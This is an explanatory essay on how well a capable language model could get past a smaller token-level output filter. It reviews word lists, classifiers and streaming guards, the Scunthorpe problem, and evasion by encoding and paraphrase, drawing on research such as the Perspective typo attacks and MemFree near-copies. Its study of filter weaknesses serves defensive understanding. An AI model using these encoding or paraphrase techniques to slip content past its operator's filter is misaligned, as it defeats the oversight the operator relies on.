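# Can a capable text generator get past a weaker token-level filter?

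## What a token-level filter sees and what limits it

A token-level filter automatically reads text as a sequence of characters, words or tokens (the short pieces a language model splits text into) and blocks or alters whatever it flags. Online services have used such filters against obscenity and spam since the 1990s, and companies now place them between language models and their users. Writers have got past them for about as long by respelling words, rewording sentences or agreeing on codes. How well a strong language model could do the same against a much smaller filter depends on what the filter can detect and why its operator doesn't install a better one.

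Filtering involves three parties. The generator, which may be a person or a language model, writes the text. The filter checks it. The receiver is the intended reader, usually a person but sometimes another program.

Suppose a phone maker runs a customer-service chatbot and wants to keep secret the release date of an unannounced phone, code-named Falcon. It puts "Falcon" on a filter's list of forbidden words. When a customer asks what is coming next, the chatbot (the generator) writes "Falcon launches on 3 March". The filter compares each word with the list, finds a match and replaces the message with "I can't help with that". The customer (the receiver) sees only the refusal. If the chatbot had written "Our next phone launches on 3 March", the filter would have found no match and the customer would have learned the date.

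### Tokens and unfinished text

A token can be a whole word, part of a word, a punctuation mark or a single character. In English it averages about four characters, or three-quarters of a word, according to OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens*. Spelling, capitals and spaces affect how text is split, so "Red", "red" and "red" with a space before it can be three different tokens. Tokenizers split rare words into pieces; in John D. Cook's *The difference between tokens and words* (2025), "trumpet" is one token while "flugelhorn" is four ("fl", "ug", "el", "horn"). A filter that compares tokens with a list therefore needs an entry for every form a forbidden word might take, and a filter that compares letters must first join the tokens back together.

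The model computes a probability for each token in its vocabulary, based on the prompt and everything it has written so far. It picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Chat services commonly stream the text, showing it as it is generated so that the user doesn't have to wait for the end. A streaming filter therefore has to check the text as it arrives. If "Falcon" is on the filter's list and the model's vocabulary splits it into "Fal" and "con", the filter can't match the word until the second token arrives, and by then the first may already be on the user's screen.

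Unfinished sentences are harder to judge than unfinished words. In *Predict, Don't React*, Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026) give the example of a reply that so far reads "To build a bomb, first you must". These words don't yet give an instruction, so a filter that looks for the first violation may pass them, although many possible endings would be dangerous. But if developers label every fragment of a harmful reply as harmful, the filter learns to flag openings like "The" and "This". OpenAI's *Streaming API responses* warns developers that partial text is harder to evaluate, and the moderation scores OpenAI supplies with a reply arrive only once the reply is complete.

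In *From Judgment to Interference*, Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025) trained several filters on whole replies, then ran them on partial replies that grew one token at a time. A filter with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) cleared 93% of harmless replies when it read them whole but only 63% when it read them in fragments. It also caught more of the harmful replies in fragments, 98% against 92%, as expected of a filter that flags more replies overall. Another 7-billion-parameter filter, trained with labels on individual tokens, cleared 98% of harmless replies while reading fragments. Training can therefore prevent most of the loss in accuracy from reading fragments, at least on replies that resemble the training data.

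Checking every token is one source of error, because it gives a filter 160 chances to be wrong on a 160-token reply. If each check raised a false alarm one time in a thousand, independently of the others, the filter would flag about 15% of harmless replies at least once. The true figure would be lower because real checks cover much of the same text, but more checks would still mean more false alarms. To reduce these, Li and colleagues stopped a reply only after the filter had flagged a minimum number of tokens. As they raised that number, the share of stopped replies that were harmful rose from about 84% to 98%, while the share of harmful replies that the filter caught fell from about 99% to 91%.

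### From word lists to language models

The simplest filter is an exact word list. Some lists match only whole words, while others match a run of letters even inside longer words. Yahoo's email service once used the second, cruder kind to stop hackers from spreading viruses. CBS News' *Yahoo! Can Make You Seem Like Yo-Yo* reported that the software changed "eval" to "review", so a job applicant who asked an employer to "evaluate" a résumé appeared to have written "reviewuate".

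A regular expression is a pattern that can match many strings. One that ignores capitalization and allows punctuation between letters can match "Falcon", "FALCON" and "F.a.l.c.o.n". Each such allowance also makes the filter more likely to flag innocent text. For example, a filter that ignores spaces will find a vulgar word at the start of "as suspected".

Statistical text classifiers learn which features go with which label from examples that people have marked acceptable or unacceptable, so nobody has to write the patterns by hand. A very simple classifier gives every word a weight, adds up the weights in a message and flags the message if the total passes a threshold. It might pass a message containing "Falcon" and "nest" but flag one containing "Falcon" and "release date". More elaborate classifiers use neural networks that take account of word order and context. *SentGuard* (Yu, Wang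 and colleagues, 2026) traces the early filters for language models to networks of this kind, such as BERT and RoBERTa.

The most capable filters are small language models trained to judge text instead of continuing it. Most of the freely available ones assess a reply only after the generator has finished it. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes one that marks each token as safe, unsafe or potentially controversial as the generator produces it. Such a filter can recognise that "our next phone" and "Falcon" refer to the same thing if its training or instructions covered that connection. Some classifiers also read the whole conversation, including the prompt.

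### The censor as a function

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, give a definition that covers all of these. Take every string of tokens that a generator could produce, and let *P* be the set of strings that the operator permits. A censor is a function *f* that works on a string *x* as follows:

*f*(*x*) = *x*, if *x* is in *P*

*f*(*x*) = *x′*, if it is not, where *x′* is some other string that is in *P*

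In the phone maker's case *x′* is the refusal. In Yahoo's it was the same email with some letters changed.

The rule that defines *P* may be syntactic or semantic. A syntactic rule restricts the form of the text, for example by banning every string on a list. A semantic rule restricts the text's meaning, for example by banning explanations of how to commit a crime. A program can check text against a list without error, but Glukhov and colleagues prove that under certain assumptions no output filter can enforce a semantic rule perfectly.

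Operators nearly always care about meaning. The phone maker wants to keep a date secret and doesn't object to the word "Falcon" itself, but its filter enforces a list, so the set of strings the filter accepts differs from the set *P* that the company has in mind. If a customer asks whether the camera is fast enough for a falcon in flight and the filter blocks the answer, that is a false positive, because the text is harmless. The opposite error is a miss, such as letting through "Our next phone launches on 3 March".

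### Cost and delay

A filter as capable as the generator should make fewer of both errors. But there is normally a large capability gap between the two, meaning a difference in computation, knowledge or skill, and much of that gap is due to limits on money and time.

Checking a reply at every token takes one filter call per token, while checking only the finished reply takes one call in total. In tests by Yu and colleagues, the average reply had 160 tokens, which they split into 16 chunks of about ten. Their filter, built on a 4-billion-parameter model, took 36 milliseconds per call. If the generator pauses after each chunk until the check finishes, the user waits an extra 16 × 36 = 576 milliseconds. Pausing after every token would add 160 × 36 milliseconds, or nearly six seconds.

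They overlap the work by keeping each chunk in a buffer, where the filter reads it while the generator writes the next one. At 160 tokens a second, the generator takes 62.5 milliseconds to write ten tokens, so the filter finishes before the next chunk is ready and only the last check adds any delay. At 320 tokens a second, the filter starts to fall behind and the extra delay grows to about 100 milliseconds. A faster generator therefore needs a faster filter, and the easiest way to speed up the filter is to make it smaller.

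Checking every token is feasible if the filter is small enough. Kavumba and colleagues timed filters at between 2.4 and 9.5 milliseconds per decision. The slowest filter took 97% as long as an 8-billion-parameter generator takes to write one token, but less than a tenth as long as a 70-billion-parameter generator takes. Using a filter the size of the generator to check every token should therefore roughly double the computation.

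Even with a quick filter, the operator must choose between delaying text and showing it unchecked. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes both options in Amazon's cloud service. By default, the service holds each chunk until the scan is done. In the other mode, it sends chunks immediately and scans them in the background, so forbidden text may appear before the filter cuts off the rest. OpenAI's *Streaming vs Blocking* describes a similar choice and recommends the faster option only for low-risk uses. The default chunk size in AWS's *StreamingConfigurations* (2026) is 50 characters, or around a dozen tokens. Longer chunks require fewer calls to the filter and provide more context for each decision, but users wait longer for each piece of text.

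### False positives and the Scunthorpe problem

When the internet provider AOL launched in the United Kingdom in 1996, people in the English town of Scunthorpe could not sign up because AOL's filter rejected the town's name, whose second to fifth letters spell an obscenity. The RISKS Digest (1996), a mailing list about computer failures, carried the story that April under the heading "AOL censors British town's name!" According to the newsletter Tedium (2016), AOL's customer support told one user that the town was now "Sconthorpe" for the purpose of signing in. A spokeswoman confirmed to the local paper that the company had renamed the town while it worked on a fix.

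Mistakes of this kind are called the "Scunthorpe problem". An operator can fix each one by adding an exception after someone complains, but the next one will be different. In 2003 a new spam filter at the House of Commons blocked emails about the Sexual Offences Bill, which Parliament was debating. It also blocked emails in Welsh, a language it did not recognise.

A filter with a low error rate can still block many harmless messages on a large service. Suppose a service carries a billion messages a day and its filter wrongly flags 0.05% of them. The filter then blocks 500,000 harmless messages a day, and half a million people if each message has a different sender. If one message in ten thousand breaks the rules and the filter catches 90% of those, it also stops 90,000 forbidden messages, so about 85% of its blocks are mistakes.

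False-alarm rates in published tests are far higher than 0.05%. Kavumba and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter filter flagged 4.5% of harmless replies in a test set that shares much of its vocabulary with dangerous requests, and a 0.3-billion-parameter version flagged 11.6%. Yu and colleagues' filter averaged 7.4% over five test sets. These sets are full of sensitive material, so everyday traffic would produce fewer false alarms, but the rate would have to be around a hundred times lower to reach the 0.05% in the example. Size alone does not solve the problem. On one of Yu and colleagues' test sets, GPT-5.5, a large general-purpose model from OpenAI used without special training, flagged 25% of harmless replies, while their own much smaller filter flagged 8%.

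The usual way to reduce false positives is to raise the threshold, so the filter acts only on high scores. Borderline messages then get through, including those worded or spelled to evade the filter.

### What counts as evasion

A generator evades the filter only if the filter passes the text and the receiver can still recover the content that the operator meant to forbid. Glukhov and colleagues point out that disguised text keeps its meaning only for a recipient who knows how to undo the disguise. A program that expects computer code, for instance, cannot use a scrambled version unless it can also unscramble it.

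If the chatbot replaces each letter of "Falcon launches on 3 March" with a random letter and the digit with a random digit, and keeps no record of the swaps, the filter passes the result. This is not evasion, because nobody can read the message and the secret stays safe. If the chatbot writes "Th@nk y0u for w8ing", that is not evasion either. It looks like an attempt to dodge a filter, and the customer understands it, but it reveals no secret. A filter that blocked it for looking odd would add another false positive.

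In May 2020, a Twitter filter kept hashtags containing the surname of Dominic Cummings, a British political adviser, off the list of trending topics. Misspelled versions such as "#cummnings" trended instead, and Language Log's *The Scunthorpe effect rides again* quotes a report that Twitter's own suggestions helped them trend. Readers could still tell who was meant. This is a borderline case of getting past a filter, because the block on the name was a false positive and the misspellings carried no content that Twitter wanted to forbid.

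The definition also needs the words "meant to forbid" because a chatbot that writes "F-a-l-c-o-n" follows the literal rule against "Falcon" but defeats its purpose. The definition doesn't require the generator to intend this. A chatbot that happens to say "our next phone" reveals as much as one that chose those words to avoid the list, and the filter can't distinguish the two because its only input is the text.

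The three methods of evasion are encoding, paraphrase and coordination. Encoding changes how the words are written, as in "F-a-l-c-o-n launches on 3 March". Paraphrase uses different words to express a meaning that any competent reader can follow, as in "The phone we haven't announced goes on sale in the first week of March". Coordination relies on something that the generator and receiver share but the filter lacks. If they have agreed that "the parcel" stands for the phone, then "The parcel arrives on the third" reveals the date in words that no list would contain. They can also split a message into individually harmless parts that the receiver puts together.

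## Encoding, or the same words in another spelling

Unlike a paraphrase, an encoding keeps the forbidden word but changes its spelling, so anyone reading the message aloud would still say the word. If the phone maker code-names its next phone Pelican and puts that word on its blocklist, or list of forbidden words, one encoding is "P3l1c@n launches on 3 March".

Encoding also differs from encryption, which scrambles a message so that only someone with a secret key can restore it. Readers of "P3l1c@n" need no key, and most could work it out without having seen such a spelling before. Morse code is an encoding too, since its rules are public. The filter's designer can find out what rule the receiver uses to recover the words and have the filter apply it before checking the text. In principle this makes encoding easier to counter than paraphrase or coordination, but people have been using it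 to get past filters since the 1980s.

### One string, two readings

Encoding works when the filter and the receiver interpret the same string by different rules. A filter that checks for exact words compares character codes, so it misses a word spelled with "3" in place of "e", while a person reading by shape, sound and context hardly notices the substitution.

*Insertion, Evasion, and Denial of Service* (Ptacek and Newsham, 1998) is the classic statement of this principle. It studied network intrusion detection systems, which search incoming traffic for strings known from earlier attacks. The traffic travels in small packets, which the receiving computer reassembles. The detection system reassembles its own copy, so it has to predict which packets the receiving computer will accept and how it will order them. If the prediction is wrong, the two machines end up with different strings.

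Suppose the packets carry the characters P, e, l, X, i, c, a, n, and the receiving computer discards the X because its packet is faulty. If the detection system doesn't check for the fault, it reads "PelXican" and finds no match, while the computer reads "Pelican". Ptacek and Newsham called this insertion. The detection system can also reject a packet that the computer accepts, and so miss part of the string. Making the system stricter about what it accepts reduces the first problem but worsens the second. All four popular commercial systems they tested were vulnerable to both.

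Better programming could fix some of these mismatches, but others depended on information the detection system didn't have. When two fragments of a packet overlapped and disagreed, Windows NT 4.0 always kept the older data, while several other operating systems sometimes kept the newer. Without information about the receiving computer's operating system, the detection system could not determine which data that computer had kept.

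Handley, Paxson and Kreibich (2001), in *Network Intrusion Detection*, proposed removing the guesswork with a "normalizer", a device in the path of the traffic that rewrites anything ambiguous before passing it on. For example, if a sender transmits the same stretch of a message twice with different contents, the normalizer can replace the second version with the first, so that the detection system and the receiving computer get the same text. They identified more than 70 such corrections. They also noted that more thorough normalization takes more memory, slows the traffic and interferes more with what the traffic was meant to do.

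Text filters also use normalisation, but with a weaker guarantee. A network normaliser changes what the receiver gets, so it can make the receiver's interpretation match the filter's. A text filter usually normalises a private copy and, if it finds nothing forbidden, passes on the original. A person may read that original differently from the filter's copy, and no technical specification defines how people read. Sending the normalised copy instead would spoil harmless text. For example, a filter that turns every "3" into an "e" would change "3 March" to "e March".

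### Leetspeak and spam

Leetspeak, which replaces letters with digits and symbols, appeared in the 1980s on bulletin board systems, forums that people dialed into from their computers. "Leet" becomes "1337" and "hacker" becomes "H4x0r". By one account, users developed it to get past filters that board operators had set up to discourage talk of hacking; by another, hackers used it to keep their pages out of keyword searches. In *Countering Malicious Content Moderation Evasion in Online Social Networks*, Huertas-García, Huertas-Tato and colleagues (2023) call the origin uncertain but have no doubt that the first uses involved evasion. Gamers later took it up as slang, so a filter that blocks all leetspeak will block a lot of harmless chat.

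The trick still worked on TikTok some forty years later. Huertas-García and colleagues searched for several terms that the platform blocks and got no results. When they replaced a letter or two with digits or symbols, the searches returned videos, including content with more than 8 million views.

Spammers had money at stake and misspelled words on a large scale. Research cited in *RETVec* (Bursztein, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) found typing errors in roughly 16% to 19% of search queries, and spammers trying to evade a filter misspell at a much higher rate. A simple statistical classifier has to learn each new spelling separately. If "Pelican" adds three points to a message's spam score, "P3l1c@n" adds nothing until someone labels enough messages that contain it. Spammers also padded their messages with innocent words to lower the score.

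### Homophones on Sina Weibo

Chinese gives writers more room for respelling than English does, because many characters share a sound. Users of Sina Weibo, a Chinese social network similar to Twitter, were already replacing censored words with words that sounded the same. Hiruncharoenvate, Lin and Gilbert automated the practice in *Algorithmically Bypassing Censorship on Sina Weibo with Nondeterministic Homophone Substitutions* (2015). For each character in a censored keyword, their program listed characters with the same sound, ignoring tone. It combined these into substitutes for the whole keyword, ranked the substitutes by how common their characters were, and picked one of the top 20 at random. Because the choice was random, Weibo could not defeat the method by banning a few popular substitutes.

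The researchers took 608 posts that Weibo had censored and posted each one twice from new accounts, once in its original form and once with the keywords replaced. Weibo published 576 of the altered posts and 552 of the originals. After 48 hours, 337 altered posts and 326 originals were still visible. That is 59% of the published posts in both cases, so the substitutions did not reduce censorship in the end.

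The alterations may have delayed removal. Among posts that Weibo removed individually, the altered ones lasted 3.94 hours on average and the originals 1.3 hours. This threefold difference is less reliable than it looks because it compares 177 altered posts with only 31 originals. The averages leave out another 195 originals that disappeared when Weibo shut down or froze the accounts that had posted them. The survival of so many originals suggests that Weibo wasn't watching closely. Hiruncharoenvate and colleagues point out that their accounts had no followers and that some of the posts concerned old news.

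The researchers' estimate of how hard it would be for Weibo to catch the altered posts is more informative. The substitutes also turn up by chance in ordinary writing, with an average of 5,510 accidental matches per keyword in a sample of 11.7 million public posts. Weibo carried about 100 million posts a day, so each keyword would produce about 47,000 false positives a day. Automatically blocking every match for the study's 422 keywords would remove nearly 20 million harmless posts a day, a fifth of Weibo's daily posts, or somewhat fewer if some posts matched several keywords. If people checked the matches instead, at 50 posts a minute, each keyword would take more than 15 hours of work a day.

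The program was designed to make its substitutes hard for Weibo to ban without also blocking unrelated posts. It cut substitutes for long keywords down to two or three characters, because a long string of odd characters would almost never occur by accident and Weibo could have banned it without blocking much else. Most readers could still follow the altered posts.

### Perspective in 2017

In early 2017, Google and its sister company Jigsaw launched Perspective, a classifier that scores how "toxic" a comment is, meaning how likely it is to drive people out of a discussion. In *Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments*, Hosseini, Kannan and colleagues (2017) took nine insulting phrases from Perspective's demonstration page and altered the insulting words by doubling a letter, swapping two letters, or adding dots or spaces. The phrases originally scored between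 79% and 91%, and the changes lowered their scores to between 2% and 20%. For example, swapping two letters in "stupid" lowered the score of "It's stupid and wrong" from 89% to 17%.

Perspective also made the opposite error, giving "It's not stupid and wrong" a score of 83%. Adding "not" made far less difference than a typo, so the scores evidently depended heavily on whether certain words appeared in their usual spelling. Not every typo worked, and random misspellings were somewhat less effective than those the researchers had chosen by trial and error.

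Hosseini and colleagues suggested spell-checking comments before scoring them, though they expected this to cause more false alarms. They also considered training the classifier on misspelled insults, but thought it impractical to cover every variant of every word.

### Counting the variants

The number of variants is indeed enormous. Suppose each letter of "Pelican" has four lookalikes, such as a digit, a symbol, an accented letter and a letter from another alphabet. Each of the seven positions then has five options, the original letter and four substitutes, and the number of possible spellings is

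5 × 5 × 5 × 5 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 5⁷ = 78,125.

If the writer can also put a full stop in any of the six gaps between letters, each spelling has 2⁶ = 64 versions and the total is exactly 5,000,000. No one would type all of these into a blocklist by hand, and a program that generated them would have to repeat the process for every other forbidden word.

Normalisation removes the need to list every spelling. The filter uses a table that converts each lookalike back to its letter, which for this word takes 7 × 4 = 28 rows. After conversion, all 78,125 spellings become "pelican", and the blocklist needs one entry. If the filter then deletes punctuation, the other 4.9 million spellings also become "pelican". Each additional letter in a word multiplies the number of spellings by at least five but adds at most four rows to the table.

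Some characters resemble more than one letter, however. A "1" may stand for "i" or "l", and a table can convert it to only one of them. The usual way round this is to treat all three as the same character, in the text and in the blocklist alike, so that "pelican" goes on the list as "pellcan". The filter would then process one of the five million spellings like this:

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Text as written | P.3.L1C@N |
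| Convert to lower case | p.3.l1c@n |
| Replace lookalikes | p.e.llcan |
| Delete remaining punctuation | pellcan |

The order matters. If the filter deleted punctuation before replacing lookalikes, it would throw away the "@" and end up with "pellcn".

Merging characters can also block harmless words. If the table treats "i" and "l" as the same letter, "fail" and "fall" become the same word, and a company that banned "fail" would block "fall" too. Each pair of characters the table merges creates more of these collisions. The table also misses any change it doesn't list, so "Pelcian", with two letters swapped, gets through.

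### Approximate matching

To catch swapped and missing letters, a filter can look for words that are close to a forbidden word. The usual measure is edit distance, the smallest number of single-letter insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one word into the other. "Pelicn" is one edit from "Pelican", but "Pelcian" is two because the swap puts the wrong letter in two positions, so a filter has to allow two edits to catch it.

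"Mexican" is also two edits away from "Pelican". If the filter counted swapping two adjacent letters as one edit, it could allow only one edit and avoid this false match, but short words have close neighbours even at that distance. A filter that allows one edit from "bomb" will block "tomb" and "comb". Approximate matching is therefore safest with long, unusual words, and Hosseini and colleagues had good reason to expect false alarms from spell-checking. A filter can reduce false alarms by exempting dictionary words, but then a writer can choose a misspelling that is a real word.

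### Models trained on misspelled text

Newer classifiers learn from examples to tolerate misspellings. They often take characters as input instead of tokens, because a tokenizer may keep "pelican" as one token but split "p3l1c@n" into fragments that rarely appear together in the classifier's training data.

RETVec, which Bursztein and colleagues developed at Google, is a small neural network that converts words into numbers for a classifier to use. It works as follows:

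1. It writes each character as 24 binary digits and takes up to 16 characters per word, which gives 384 digits.
2. It compresses these into a list of 256 numbers.
3. During training, its developers adjust the network so that two versions of the same word get similar lists and different words get dissimilar ones.

A classifier that has learned about "pelican" can treat "pelicsn" in much the same way, even if it has never been trained on that spelling. The network's training data included 88.8 million distinct words from 157 languages, plus random strings. The developers made 20 copies of each and put random typos into 16 of them. The network needs only enough variants to learn what misspelling generally looks like, so it doesn't matter that nobody can train on all of them.

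In tests where 20% of words contained a typo, classifiers using RETVec were up to 15% more resilient than those using other methods. But the developers changed at most a quarter of the characters in any training word. "P3l1c@n" changes three letters out of seven (43%), so words altered this heavily were not part of RETVec's training. According to TechRadar's *Google unveils new next generation security system to keep your Gmail account*, Google's list of alterations includes lookalike characters and leetspeak as well as ordinary typos.

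Google (2023) put RETVec into Gmail's spam classifier and reported that the detection rate rose by 38% while the false positive rate fell by 19.4%. Moving a threshold improves one of these and worsens the other, so a gain in both means the classifier itself got better. If the 38% is a relative increase, the old detection rate must have been below about 72%, or the new one would exceed 100%. The figure therefore probably describes one classifier among several, or particularly difficult spam, rather than everything Gmail blocks. The change also cut the model's use of Google's AI chips by 83%. RETVec has only 230,000 parameters, so an operator doesn't need a large or slow filter to handle misspelling.

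Jigsaw took a similar approach with Perspective. In *A New Generation of Perspective API*, Lees, Sorensen and colleagues (2022) built a model that reads bytes, the units in which computers store characters. To test it, they replaced up to half the letters in a set of English comments with lookalikes. The new model beat the older Perspective and two other models at every level of replacement, but all of them got worse as more letters were replaced.

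Lees and colleagues then trained the new model further on comments with 30% of the letters altered, and its score returned to 86.0, its level on unaltered text. The score is the percentage of cases in which a model ranks a randomly chosen toxic comment above a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing would get 50. A token-based model with the same extra training reached 84.5, about two points short of its original level. Most of the recovery thus came from training on altered text, and a smaller part from reading bytes. Both models were tested on the same kind of alteration they had been trained on, but a real writer has no reason to use only that kind.

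Jigsaw deployed the new design in December 2021, but only for ten languages that Perspective had not covered before. English stayed on the older models at first. Perspective also had weaknesses besides spelling. In *Critical Perspectives*, Piedras, Rosenblatt and Wilkins (2023) tested it after the update on a benchmark of what they call "adversarial semantics" and found "troubling shortcomings" in several categories of toxic language.

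A filter can also look for the disguise itself. Huertas-García and colleagues wrote a program that disguises important words in ordinary text with leetspeak, inserted punctuation or rearranged syllables. They used its output in five languages to train a detector that marks each disguised word and names the technique. The detector's overall F1 score was 0.88, where 1 would mean it labelled every disguised word correctly with no false alarms. The score was lowest for English, at 0.81. Rearranged syllables were harder to detect than leetspeak or punctuation, presumably because a word like "canPeli" contains only ordinary letters.

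Such a detector flags odd spelling whether or not the content is forbidden, so on a gaming forum it would often flag harmless slang. It suits a company chatbot much better, because the chatbot rarely needs to output words like "P3l1c@n". Its operator can block disguised words without decoding them, provided the filter makes exceptions for things like passwords, product codes and computer code.

### Filters of 2025 and 2026

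These tests date from 2023 or earlier, so applying them to current filters is partly inference. Exact word lists haven't changed and are as easy to evade as ever, but general language models are replacing dedicated toxicity scorers. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as Perspective's last day and cites lower demand for a standalone tool. On the support forum of Discourse, a maker of online community software, a reply to a question about Perspective recommends a language-model feature that customers already use for the same job.

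Small language models should handle common encodings well. Their training data contains plenty of typos and leetspeak, and they can use the rest of the sentence to work out an altered word, as a human reader does. They could also speed up the review described in the Weibo study. The 4-billion-parameter filter that Yu and colleagues timed took 36 milliseconds per call, so one copy could check a keyword's 47,000 daily matches in about 28 minutes, compared with 15 hours for a person. The filter might make more mistakes than the person, but Weibo would no longer have to choose between blocking a fifth of its traffic and hiring a large number of reviewers.

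Encoding probably still works where the receiver can decode something that the filter can't. Few such cases remain when the receiver is a person reading at normal speed, because a filter can learn a spelling that people read easily. If the receiver is a program, or a person willing to use one, the text no longer has to be readable, and a strong model may know public encodings that a much smaller filter handles badly. The operator of a chatbot can still refuse to send text that the filter can't read. That rule would stop both "P3l1c@n" and Morse code, but it would let through any secret that the chatbot gave away in ordinary, correctly spelled English.

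## Paraphrase, or the same meaning in other words

A paraphrase such as "Our new handset goes on sale in the first week of March" reveals the phone maker's secret without using odd spellings or any word on the company's blocklist. A filter that looks for disguised text will not flag it.

Normalisation doesn't help either. It works on encodings because a lookalike such as "3" stands for the same letter in any sentence, so a short table covers it. Words have no such fixed equivalents. "Launches" means "goes on sale" for a phone and "lifts off" for a rocket. Other paraphrases have no part that a table could match with the original. "You can buy our next phone three days after February ends" reveals the date only to a reader who works it out. "I'd wait until March before buying a phone" reveals part of the secret, and the operator has to decide whether that is too much. To convert every wording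 of a message to one standard form, a program would have to work out what the message means, which a lookup table can't do.

### Hard cases at the border

A substitution is an encoding if the message sounds the same when read aloud, and a paraphrase if the wording changes. By this test, writing "&" for "and" is an encoding and writing "handset" for "phone" is a paraphrase, though both pairs could pass for synonyms.

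A translation is a paraphrase by the same test if its readers know the other language. The filter can translate the text back before checking it, much as it would decode Morse. But "Unser nächstes Telefon erscheint am 3. März" can be translated into English in many ways. The filter gets only one of them, perhaps "Our next phone comes out on 3 March", and still has to recognise that wording.

Renaming variables in computer code is harder to classify as a paraphrase or an encoding. A variable is a name that a programmer picks for a stored value, and changing "number" to "nombre" throughout a program alters what a person reads but not what the computer does. This looks like a paraphrase, but a fixed rule can undo it, so the filter's designer can handle it as easily as an encoding. The rule renames the first variable in each program v1, the second v2 and so on, which makes the original and the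 renamed program match again.

### A filter against copying

Language models memorise some of their training text and can reproduce it, which may infringe copyright or expose private information. One remedy is a filter that compares the output with that text. Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *Preventing Generation of Verbatim Memorization in Language Models*, built a very strict filter of this kind and studied what still got through.

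Their method, MemFree decoding, checks n-grams, which are runs of *n* consecutive tokens. They set *n* to 10. Each new token goes through these steps:

1. The filter joins the model's most likely next token to the previous nine and looks up the resulting ten-token run in a list of runs from the training text.
2. If the run is on the list, the filter sets that token's probability to zero and tries the next most likely one.
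3. The model adds the first token that passes.

A simpler filter would wait for the whole reply and reject it if it matched. But a model that assigns very high probability to a memorised passage may produce the same reply on every attempt, leaving the user with nothing. The simpler filter would also pass a reply that copies several sentences and then diverges from the source.

The training text was the Pile, a public collection of about 800 gigabytes, which is far too much to search at every token. Ippolito and colleagues therefore stored the list in a Bloom filter, a long row of bits that all start at 0. To add an entry, a program uses several formulas to turn its text into positions in the row, one per formula, and sets the bits there to 1. To look up an entry, the program computes its positions again. A listed entry always has 1s at all its positions, so if any of those bits is 0, the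 entry is not on the list. If all of them are 1, the entry is probably on the list, but this can be a false positive, because other entries may have set the same bits.

For *N* entries and a false positive rate *p*, the row needs

*m* = −*N* ln *p* / (ln 2)² bits.

At the 1% rate that Ippolito and colleagues used, this comes to about 9.6 bits per entry, regardless of the entry's length, and each lookup checks seven positions. One processor core did 10,000 lookups in 50 milliseconds. A list of every ten-token run in the Pile would have taken 40.5 gigabytes. Ippolito and colleagues kept only runs that occur at least ten times, because models are most likely to memorise repeated text. This cut the size to 1.6 gigabytes.

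The filter can thus guarantee that no listed run appears in the output. However, many ten-token runs are ordinary phrases or names, so the filter also blocks some of these. In one set of human-written summaries of US bills, 89% contained at least one run that the filter would block, such as the title of an existing law.

### What the models wrote instead

Ippolito and colleagues tested GPT-Neo, a family of models with 125 million to 6 billion parameters trained on the Pile. They gave each model the first 50 tokens of a training passage and had it write the next 50. Without the filter, the largest model continued more than 12,000 passages word for word. With the filter, it did so for four, all too rare in the training text to be on the filter's list.

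Some of the other continuations were near-copies, with altered spacing or punctuation, a spelling mistake, or a substitute such as "&" for "and". The researchers counted these using BLEU, a score based on how many runs of one to four words two texts share. Identical texts score 1, and the researchers treated anything above 0.75 as a near-copy. One continuation that scored 0.79 had "a product" instead of "the product", a missing word and some different punctuation. The researchers chose the threshold by reading examples and warn that it may overcount or undercount near-copies.

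A copy needs few changes to pass the filter. Suppose the filter forces a different token at position 1. Every ten-token run that includes position 1 is now new, so the model can copy positions 2 to 10 exactly. The filter next intervenes at position 11. Over 50 tokens, that makes five changes and leaves 90% of the passage intact. In the experiment, most continuations needed fewer than five changes.

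A model needs no motive to paraphrase its way past a filter. Nobody told GPT-Neo about the filter or asked it to get round one, and the filter intervened only after the model had computed its probabilities. Suppose a chatbot has written "Our next phone launches on" and gives "3" a probability of 70%, "March" 15%, "the" 10% and everything else 5%. If a filter removes "3", the remaining probabilities are scaled up to total 100%, so "March" rises to 50% and "the" to 33%. The likely results are "March 3" and "the third of March", both of which reveal the date. A fluent generator spreads its probability over many wordings of the same thing, so removing one leaves the others available. This differs from a model working around a restriction to finish a task, where the restriction itself affects what the model does.

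Near-copies also appeared when no filter was running. Counting memorised passages by BLEU instead of exact matches gave up to twice as many, and an exact-match filter would have missed all the additional ones.

Still, the filter usually prevented near-copies. It greatly reduced the similarity between continuations and originals, especially for passages that occur often in the training text. Larger models copied more closely without the filter, but with it the average score stayed at around 0.6 for every model size, so within this range a more capable generator did no better against the filter.

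The experiment is also weaker evidence about paraphrase than it might seem. Changes of spacing, capitals or punctuation are encodings, not paraphrases, and the filter would have caught many of them if the text had been normalised first. Most of the true paraphrases were slight. Because the filter compared only wording, the results can't show how often a model's rewording would get past a filter trained to judge meaning.

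### Copilot's filter

GitHub's Copilot suggests code to programmers as they type. In June 2022, GitHub added an option to block suggestions that match public code for 150 characters or more, ignoring whitespace, according to its *Preview* (2022). Ippolito and colleagues turned this option on and typed the beginning of a well-known function from the video game Quake, and Copilot stopped before completing it. When they translated the variable names in the beginning into another language, Copilot finished the function in the same style and the filter didn't block it. Changing a name that appears on most lines leaves few unbroken stretches of 150 characters that match the original.

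The user set the style in that test, though a French programmer might do the same without thinking about the filter. Copilot also produced near-copies, with misspellings or different capitals or whitespace, when the researchers just gave it text that appears in many places online. The whitespace differences were a surprise because the filter was supposed to ignore whitespace, and the researchers suspected that Copilot had replaced tabs with spaces. They give examples but no failure rate, so their work doesn't show how common such near-copies were.

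Other models could change style in this way too. Ippolito and colleagues gave a version of GPT-3 the openings of 42 open-source licences, and it continued 30 of them closely enough to count as memorised. When they put the openings in capitals, it still continued 13 that closely, also in capitals.

According to GitHub's documentation, matches to public code typically occur in less than 1% of suggestions. That figure can include only the matches that GitHub's system detects, so it doesn't show how many altered copies get through.

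### Near-copies in 2025 and 2026

GPT-Neo is small and old by 2026 standards, but later work supports the explanation. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, measured how models spread probability over variants of memorised text. They counted a 50-token continuation as a near-copy if at most five token insertions, deletions or substitutions would turn it into the original. For one passage of *The Great Gatsby*, a 13-billion-parameter Llama model had a 14.3% chance of producing the exact text and at least a 71.6% chance of producing either that or a near-copy.

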